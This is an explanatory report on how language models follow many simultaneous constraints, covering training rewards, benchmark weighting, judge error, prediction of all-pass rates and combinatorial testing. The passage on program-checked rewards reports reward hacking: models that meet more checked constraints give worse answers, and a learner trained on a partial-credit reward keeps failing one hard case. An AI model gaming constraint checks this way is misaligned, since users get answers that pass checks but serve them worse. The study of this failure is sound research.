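A program can identify exactly which constraint a draft breaks, while a model that checks itself may repeat its original mistake. Feedback from a program more than doubled the success rates of Claude Opus 4.6 on tool tasks and GPT-5.2 on pencil puzzles. The program has to recheck every constraint after each revision, because the repair may have broken one that passed before.

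Software can also prevent some violations through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break a rule, such as a digit when the answer must contain none. Vasileva mentions this approach but did not test it. Constrained decoding suits rules about form, but it cannot ensure that the answer is true or useful.

A solver goes further by handling the interactions between constraints, which is why small models with solvers could complete logic grids that they could not solve in text. A program containing the airline's baggage rules would calculate prices in the same way, so the model would only have to supply the facts about the passenger and the bag.

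A database that stores each rule as a separate entry also has to store how the rules interact. A search for a bag that is both too heavy and too large would return charges of $100 and $150, and a model that added them would overcharge the passenger, so the database also needs the rule that only the higher charge applies. Similarly, a list of risky drug pairs can miss a risk that depends on three facts.

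### Training on long lists of constraints

RECAST is a set of about 30,000 training examples with an average of 13.4 constraints each. To build it, Guo and colleagues took existing answers and identified constraints that each one already satisfied, such as a certain length or tone. They added these constraints to the original request and had several models write new answers. The constraints were nearly always compatible because an existing answer had already met all of them.

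The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on these examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward equal to the share of constraints met. The table compares the resulting all-pass rates with those of the same model trained on the original data.

| Training | 5 constraints | 10 | 15 | All available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 19.5% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| RECAST examples | 18.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
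| RECAST examples, then reinforcement learning | 17.0% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 6.5% |

The training helped with ten or more constraints but not with five. Guo and colleagues report an average of 32% for the fully trained model, but that figure includes separate rates for program-checked and judged constraints. The all-pass rate alone averaged 10.9%, compared with 7.4% for the original data.

The test prompts came from the same collection as the training examples, so results on other benchmarks are better evidence that the skill generalizes. The rate of meeting all constraints rose from 55.4% to 61.8% on FollowBench, which has up to five constraints, and from 73.9% to 77.4% on IFEval.

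Guo and colleagues also trained versions of a model on examples with at most five, ten or fifteen constraints. Each version did best on tests with a similar number of constraints, so training on short lists did not fully prepare a model for long ones. Training transferred better between kinds of constraint. A model trained only on judged constraints beat the model trained on the original data on program-checked constraints, and a model trained only on program-checked constraints beat it on judged ones. Training on both kinds worked best.

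### Training with program-checked rewards

IFBench, a benchmark from the research institute Ai2, comes with a training method that rewards the model based on programs' checks of its answers. The 58 types of constraint in the test are different from those used in training. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) credits the method with substantial gains on program-checked benchmarks.

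The form of the reward affects what a model learns in training. A model rewarded only for meeting every constraint learns nothing from a prompt on which all its attempts fail. If the reward is instead based on the share of constraints met, the model can score well while always failing the same hard constraint.

A small experiment by Yamashita and colleagues shows how this second problem can leave an interaction unsolved. A simple learner, much smaller than a language model, had to write a program that prints "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. The researchers tested the programs on the numbers from 1 to 60, where only 33 is a multiple of both. After about 150,000 sampled programs, a learner rewarded for its share of correct outputs got 98% of the outputs right on average, but had only a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right.

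The researchers' own method, POLPO, ranks one answer above another only if the first passes every check the second passes and at least one more, so a gain on one check can't make up for a loss on another. With POLPO, the chance of getting 33 right was 99.3%.

Yamashita and colleagues then used POLPO to train Qwen3 4B on the data released with IFBench. The table compares the all-pass rates with the rates we would expect if each constraint passed independently at the rate for prompts with one constraint.

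| | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1% | 29.9% | 18.5% | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| Expected from *k* = 1 | 56.1% | 31.5% | 17.7% | 9.9% | 5.6% |
| After training | 92.1% | 69.7% | 54.9% | 33.8% | 26.2% |
| Expected from *k* = 1 | 92.1% | 84.8% | 78.1% | 72.0% | 66.3% |

Training made single constraints far more reliable and raised the all-pass rate at five constraints sevenfold, to 26%. With accumulation alone, that rate would have been 66%, so load, interaction or harder constraints in the longer prompts must account for the difference. Training with a reward for the share of constraints met produced a similar pattern, with 90.1% at one constraint and 20.5% at five. The test prompts used the same types of constraint as the training prompts, so these gains don't show whether training helps with unfamiliar types.

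On a second dataset, MulDimIF, training also seems to have improved how models handle combinations of constraints. Prompts at the easiest level have one or two constraints, and those at the hardest have four to eight, or about four times as many. If constraints failed independently, the success rate at the hardest level would be roughly the fourth power of the rate at the easiest.

| MulDimIF | Easiest level | Hardest level | Expected at the hardest level |
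|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.3% | 32.3% | 53% |
| After training | 96.6% | 85.7% | 87% |

After training, accumulation accounts for nearly all of the remaining decline. This estimate is rough because the levels also differ in how varied their constraints are. The model had again trained on prompts from the same source, so it may have learned these particular combinations instead of a general way to handle interacting constraints.

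*MDP-GRPO* (June 2026), a related method for models with 2 and 3 billion parameters, also produced its largest gains on more complex instructions. It addresses prompts on which all sampled answers earn the same reward. Recent training data still tends to have few constraints per prompt. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses two to six and checks each one with a program written by a language model.

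### Rubrics and unfamiliar constraints

AdvancedIF, which Kutomanov summarises, uses rubrics for requirements that no program can check, such as keeping to a persona. Experts wrote up to 20 criteria for each of 1,645 conversations. A model judge applies the criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets them all. Reinforcement learning with this result as the reward raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 percentage points. This gain is smaller than those from program-checked training, but the method covers requirements that the others leave out. Any mistakes the judge makes also become part of the reward.

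IFBench's separate test constraints give some indication of how models handle unfamiliar types of constraint. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026) reported scores of 82.9% for Grok 4.20, 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.9% for GPT-5.5, while the leading Claude models scored between 54% and 59%. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the benchmark on many models, told Ai2 that training in coding or tool use rarely improves instruction following. IFBench scores mostly reflect reliability on one or two constraints. Claude Opus 4.7 did poorly on IFBench but came second of 15 models on Vasileva's lists of up to twelve constraints.

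A model can also score well on constraints while giving a worse answer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* used three model judges and found that leading models that met more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. This correlation between models does not prove that training on constraints caused the difference. But a reward that counts only constraints does not reward a model for answering the question, unless a useful answer is one of the constraints it checks.

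## What tests built on simple cases can and cannot show

A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's cases. Most IFBench prompts have one or two constraints, so a higher IFBench score may not mean better results on requests with six constraints. To estimate how often a model will succeed in ordinary use, a developer needs the model's pass rate at each level of complexity and the share of real requests at each level.

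### One model and two mixes of cases

Suppose a model satisfies every constraint in 95% of requests with one constraint, 80% of those with three and 45% of those with six. If a benchmark contains mostly simple cases but a company's customers mostly send more complex requests, the benchmark score can overstate how often the model will satisfy every constraint for those customers.

| | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 6 | Overall pass rate |
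|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's all-pass rate | 95% | 80% | 45% | |
| Share of the benchmark | 80% | 15% | 5% | 90% |
| Share of customers' requests | 20% | 40% | 40% | 69% |

If *w*ₖ is the share of cases with *k* constraints and *p*ₖ is the all-pass rate on them, then:

overall pass rate = Σₖ *w*ₖ × *p*ₖ

The same model fails about one benchmark case in ten and almost one customer request in three.

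The benchmark score hardly depends on the hardest cases, which are the requests with six constraints. If the model went from failing all of them to passing all of them, its score would rise only from 88% to 93%, but its overall success rate for the customers would rise from 51% to 91%.

The benchmark can also rank the worse model higher. A second model with rates of 90%, 82% and 65% would score 88% on the benchmark, two points below the first, but would satisfy 77% of the customers' requests.

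Publishing the benchmark results separately for each *k* would help, but only if there are enough complex cases. A benchmark of 500 prompts with this mix has only 25 with six constraints, so the 45% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Reweighting assumes that requests with the same *k* are equally hard in the benchmark and in use. If the customers' constraints interact more than the benchmark's, the 69% estimate is too high.

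### IFEval and harder tests

IFEval is a test made up mostly of simple cases. Xu and colleagues report that leading models now score close to the maximum on it, but the best model they tested passed fewer than half of ComplexIF's program-checked tasks. A benchmark is *saturated* when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates good models from better ones. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that most tests in his company's combined index saturate within about six months of being added.

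A simple test can hide large differences even before it saturates. Harada and colleagues built two harder benchmarks in 2025. ManyIFEval takes 216 writing tasks from IFEval and presents each with one to ten instructions. StyleMBPP takes 500 programming problems and adds one to six style rules, such as a maximum line length. Programs check every instruction. The table compares the all-pass rates of three models with similar IFEval scores.

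| Model | IFEval | ManyIFEval, one instruction | ManyIFEval, five | ManyIFEval, ten | StyleMBPP, six rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.1% | 96% | 63% | 19% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 94% | 57% | 21% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.1% | 95% | 40% | 2% | 11% |

The three models score within two points of one another on IFEval and on single instructions. With six style rules, their scores range from 1% to 68%, and the model with the best IFEval score does worst.

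Simple cases can also hide an improvement. When Harada and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of o3-mini from low to high, its all-pass rate rose from 97% to 100% with one instruction, but from 53% to 78% with ten. All of these models now have successors, but the same problem affects any test on which models score near the maximum, because small differences in reliability compound as the list of instructions grows.

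Simpler tests may be more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often they fail. Xu and colleagues ran seven open models on IFBench and ComplexIF. The two rankings largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.82, but every model scored about half as high on ComplexIF as on IFBench. ComplexIF takes its program-checked constraints from IFBench, so other pairs of tests may agree less. Broad measures of ability are a weaker guide. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index, but Gemini led by more than 18 points on IFBench.

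Even on a simple test, wording can affect whether a model succeeds. Kutomanov describes an experiment in which Dong and colleagues wrote several close variants of each IFEval task and gave credit only when a model solved them all. GPT-5, the most robust model, lost 18.3% of its original score, and the least robust lost 61.8%. Some of this loss occurs because each variant is another chance to fail.

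### How a model judge can hide the decline

A lenient judge can make complex cases look easier than they are. Harada and colleagues scored answers to ManyIFEval both with programs and with GPT-4o as a judge.

| Instructions | Passed by the programs | Passed by the judge | Failed by the programs | Failed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 57.4% | 81.5% | 42.6% | 18.5% |
| Ten | 21.3% | 65.7% | 78.7% | 34.3% |

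Between five and ten instructions, the all-pass rate fell by 36 points according to the programs but by only 16 according to the judge.

The judge does not seem to have become more lenient on longer lists. It failed 43% as many answers as the programs did at five instructions, and 44% as many at ten. It may have missed about the same share of bad answers at both lengths, and so missed more on the longer lists because they produced more bad answers.

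If so, a researcher could correct the judge's scores. Suppose the judge never rejects a good answer and accepts a share *m* of the bad ones. Then:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

The results for five instructions imply that *m* is about 57%. Using that value, the formula corrects the judge's 65.7% at ten instructions to 21%, almost the same as the programs' figure. This is only one comparison, and some judges also reject good answers, as SEQUOR's did. Still, the close match suggests that reliable labels for a sample of answers could be used to correct much of a judge's error.

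Judges also disagree with one another. In ComplexIF, any two of the three judges gave the same verdict on 94–96% of individual requirements. Each judge passes most requirements, so much of this agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.53 to 0.64. Tasks have about seven requirements each, so if disagreements were independent, a 5% disagreement rate would make two judges differ on at least one requirement in about 30% of tasks.

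The result also depends on what researchers count as success. The model in the NHS study nearly always recognised whether a patient had a medication problem, but it got fewer than half of the reviews fully right.

### Predicting long lists from short ones

Testing every combination of instructions is impractical, so Harada and colleagues tried to predict all-pass rates from a sample. They fitted their predictors on about half of the ManyIFEval prompts and tested them on the rest, which had different writing tasks. No combination of five instructions appeared in both halves.

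The simplest successful predictor was a logistic regression that used only *n*, the number of instructions. It fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, for each model:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *n*

Here *p* is the all-pass rate. The table shows the average error of several predictors in percentage points across six models.

| Basis of the prediction | Five instructions | Ten instructions |
|---|---|---|
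| Product of each instruction's pass rate when given alone | 21 | 34 |
| Product of each instruction's pass rate in lists of the same length | 4 | 2 |
| Number of instructions only | 4 | 2 |
| Number and types of instructions | 3 | 2 |

On both benchmarks, the number of instructions alone predicted the all-pass rate to within about 10 percentage points. The prediction errors at ten instructions are small partly because three of the six models had all-pass rates below 5% at that number.

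The first two rows show why single-instruction tests are not enough. GPT-4o's 94% success rate on single instructions would give it a 54% chance of following all ten if nothing else changed, but the actual rate was 21%. Multiplying the pass rates for individual instructions in ten-instruction lists gave a far more accurate estimate. Most of the unexpected loss in this benchmark therefore came from a load effect, which single-instruction tests cannot measure. But researchers can use the more accurate method only if they already have results from long lists.

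Predicting beyond the tested range was harder. When Harada and colleagues fitted the regression only on prompts with up to five instructions, its average error at ten instructions was 15 points, compared with 3 points when they fitted it on prompts with up to nine. On StyleMBPP, a regression fitted on up to three rules had an average error of 14 points at six. Its predictions hardly reflected the differences between models, and their correlation with the actual results was 0.28.

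Extrapolating from simple cases is hard partly because the prediction depends on the shape of the curve chosen. A logistic curve through GPT-4o's results at one and five instructions predicts a 6% success rate at ten, while squaring its five-instruction rate predicts 33%. Both methods are reasonable, but the actual rate was 21%, far from either prediction. Vasileva's formula, fitted on up to eight constraints, did accurately predict the average per-constraint pass rate at nine to twelve, but only as an average across 15 models, on lists drawn from the same pool.

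### When the number of constraints is a poor guide

The number of instructions predicted performance well in ManyIFEval partly because lists of the same length were alike. They drew on the same 15 types of instruction, and software had excluded conflicts between instructions. Harada and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold for conditional rules, procedures with several steps or instructions about meaning, none of which they tested.

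Adding rule 3 to the airline's price list increases the number of rules by one, but it changes the price only for members on basic fares. Adding an unrelated rule about pet carriers would also increase the number by one. A predictor that uses only the number of rules would treat the two additions as equal, although only rule 3 requires a model to override another rule.

New interactions cause a similar problem. Tightening the word limit in the manager's notice makes the notice harder to write but doesn't change the number of constraints. Even the regression that included instruction types could have missed this because, as Harada and colleagues describe it, the regression had no terms for particular pairs of instructions.

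In StyleMBPP, the effect of the number of rules is hard to separate from the effect of which rules are included. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's all-pass rate was 96% with one rule, 29% with five and 1% with six. A logistic curve through the first two figures predicts 13% at six. The benchmark has only six rules, so every six-rule prompt included the line-length limit, which Claude almost always broke in that setting. A sixth of the possible five-rule lists leave it out. The drop from five rules to six may therefore reflect the line-length limit as much as the number of rules.

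A model may also change its strategy, as o4-mini seems to have done in IFScale when it spent far less time on the longest lists. No one could have predicted this change by fitting a curve to results from the shorter lists.

People cannot reliably identify the safe cases by their apparent difficulty either. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared the performance of older GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models with human judgements of task difficulty. The models failed more often on tasks that people found harder, but the study found no level of difficulty low enough to guarantee a correct answer.

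### Covering every pair of conditions

Software engineers use *combinatorial testing* to test combinations of conditions without trying them all. They choose a small set of cases, called a *covering array*, that includes every combination of settings for any two conditions, or any three, while the other conditions vary.

Ten yes-or-no conditions have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. There are 45 pairs of conditions, and each pair has four possible patterns (both yes, both no, and two with one of each), which makes 180 patterns to cover. One case covers 45 of them at once. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give a method that covers all 180 in six cases:

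| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| C | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| D | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| E | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
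| F | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

Each condition is "yes" in three of the five cases B to F, and no two conditions have the same three. Any two conditions are therefore both "yes" in at least one case, which covers "yes, yes". Each is also "yes" in a case where the other is "no", which covers "yes, no" and "no, yes". Case A covers "no, no".

The number of cases needed grows slowly as conditions are added. The same method covers every pair among 126 conditions with ten cases. Covering every triple takes more cases, and the minimum for ten conditions is 12.

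The airline's price list shows the benefit. Changing one condition at a time took five cases and missed a model that ignored rule 3 and always added both extra charges. Five cases are also enough to cover every pair of the four conditions:

| Passenger and bag | Correct price | Faulty model's price |
|---|---|---|
| Non-member, standard fare, bag within both limits | $40 | $40 |
| Member, basic fare, too heavy | $140 | $100 |
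| Member, basic fare, too large | $190 | $150 |
| Member, standard fare, too heavy and too large | $150 | $250 |
| Non-member, basic fare, too heavy and too large | $190 | $290 |

With the same number of cases, the tester now sees four wrong prices instead of none. But the set could still miss a mistake that occurs only when three or more conditions combine. For example, it includes no member on a basic fare whose bag exceeds both limits, so it would not reveal an error confined to that case.

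### How many conditions trigger a software fault

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has collected evidence on how many conditions trigger a software failure. In one medical device recall, a ventilator could fail only when its altitude setting was zero and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. A test of either condition alone would have missed the fault. The table gives cumulative results for two applications. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) provides the NASA figures, and *Advanced Combinatorial Test Methods for System Reliability* (2010), by the same researchers, provides the approximate web server figures.

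| Application | One condition | Up to two | Up to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA application | 67% | 93% | 98% |
| Web server | about 40% | about 70% | almost 90% |

No failure in the studies needed more than four to six conditions, a pattern that NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the interaction rule. Tests of pairs alone may miss 10% to 40% of faults or more, so Kuhn and colleagues recommend testing larger combinations for critical software. NIST warns that even these tests cannot guarantee finding every defect. An earlier NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, covers six studies, one of which used deliberately inserted errors, and describes the evidence as "certainly not conclusive". Faults that need an unusual combination of many conditions may also be missing from such studies because nobody has found them.

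Testing small combinations of conditions may work less well for language models than for conventional programs. A conventional program often fails because of a particular branch in its code, such as one that runs only when pressure is low and volume is high. A language model can fail because many constraints together make each one less reliable. No particular pair or triple triggers that kind of failure, so a test of small combinations could miss it.

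Because output varies, a test of a language model can also pass in one run and fail in the next without any change to the system, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. If runs are independent, a tester needs 14 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 20% of runs, and 59 for one that occurs in 5%. At 59 runs each, the six cases in the covering array would take 354 runs.

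The tester also has to know the right answer to each case. A short program can calculate every baggage fee, but a medication review may need an expert. Sometimes a tester can instead check how answers relate to each other, a method software engineers call *metamorphic testing*. For example, swapping the order of two drugs in a question should not change the model's answer about how they interact. This can reveal an inconsistency without a reference answer, but a model that is consistently wrong will pass.

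Existing uses of covering arrays with neural networks do not resolve these doubts. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that researchers have used them to generate varied test inputs, not to predict how interactions affect a model's behaviour. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues applied a related method to the order of answers in multiple-choice questions. Four answers can appear in 24 orders, but six of those orders are enough to cover every possible sequence of any three answers. For some questions, at least half of the reordered versions changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer. The study tested an old model's sensitivity to order, not its ability to apply interacting rules.

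### A reporting standard

A benchmark that supports conclusions about complex cases should report the following results.

| Result to report | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|
| All-pass rate and number of prompts at each *k* | Letting many simple cases hide failures on complex ones |
| Per-constraint pass rate at each *k* | Confusing accumulation with a load effect |
| Evidence that each request has a correct answer | Blaming the model for impossible requests |
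| Pass rate for the same constraints given alone, on the same tasks | Blaming the combination for constraints that are hard by themselves |
| Results from several runs of each prompt | Treating a lucky answer as reliable success |
| The scorer's error rate at each *k* | Mistaking the judge's errors for the model's |
| Mix of constraint counts and interactions in the intended use | Applying a benchmark average to a different workload |

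ManyIFEval meets much of this standard. Harada and colleagues kept the tasks the same as they added instructions, used only compatible instructions, checked answers with programs and published both pass rates for each number of instructions. They also measured how well each instruction worked alone. But they checked whether the benchmark gave stable results by repeating runs on only one model, GPT-4o mini, and they did not estimate the mix of instructions in any real application.

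Such a test doesn't need to be very large if it is only used to fit a curve. Harada and colleagues found that about 500 ManyIFEval prompts, or 50 at each instruction count, gave stable predictions. Reporting the success rate at a single count takes more prompts. If the true rate is around 50%, 50 independent prompts give a margin of error of about 14 points, and 400 give one of about 5.

Five answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, as Vasileva's retry trial showed, so 100 prompts answered five times each provide less information than 500 different prompts answered once each. Kutomanov cites work by Miller on the same problem with related questions, such as several questions about one text. Accounting for the relation between questions made standard errors on real benchmarks up to three times as large.

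Checking that a request has a correct answer should not remove the hard cases, though ComplexIF's filter may have done so. Instead of filtering, researchers can start from a known solution and derive the requirements from it, as ZebraLogic and RECAST did. A correct answer then exists even if no model can find it.

Purpura and colleagues' benchmark, MOSAIC, has 4,000 prompts with 1 to 20 constraints each. They chose the prompts from a pool of more than 765,000 so that each of the 21 constraints would appear about equally often at every list length, and nearly so at every position in the list. This makes it easier to separate the effect of a constraint's content from the effects of list length and position. The benchmark does not reproduce the mix of prompts in real use, but researchers can weight the pass rate at each length to match any workload.

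### The case for simple tests

Tests with very many constraints can be as unrepresentative as tests with only one. The real requests in *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* averaged 3.5 constraints, far fewer than the twelve constraints in Vasileva's longest lists or the 500 words in IFScale's. If most requests to an application are simple, a benchmark with mostly simple cases may estimate the overall pass rate well.

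Complex cases may account for many of the failures even when they are a small share of the benchmark. In the worked example, requests with six constraints make up 5% of the benchmark and produce 28% of the failures. A developer who cares about those failures still needs to measure reliability on complex cases separately.

A test with many constraints can still be unrealistic if the constraints are artificial. For example, Purpura and colleagues criticise IFEval's rules about the number of words in capital letters because such rules have little to do with real applications. A test of three rules from an actual insurance policy could be more useful to an insurer than a test of twelve rules about spelling and sentence counts.

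Simple tests are also the best way to find out why a model fails. If a model cannot count sentences when that is its only constraint, interaction between constraints is not needed to explain why it miscounts when given ten. Kutomanov's meaningless texts are designed to remove interaction, so any decline must come from something else. These tests are cheap to run and often easy to check with a program, so a developer can repeat them whenever a model changes.

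A low score on simple cases is usually stronger evidence about complex cases than a high score. A model that often breaks a rule given alone will rarely follow it reliably when more rules are added, though small improvements do occur. In ManyIFEval, Llama 3.1 8B followed 82% of instructions given alone and 88% of those given in pairs, but when given ten, it followed all of them in only 2% of answers. Qwen2.5-72B followed 95% of instructions given alone, but it also followed all ten in only 2% of answers.
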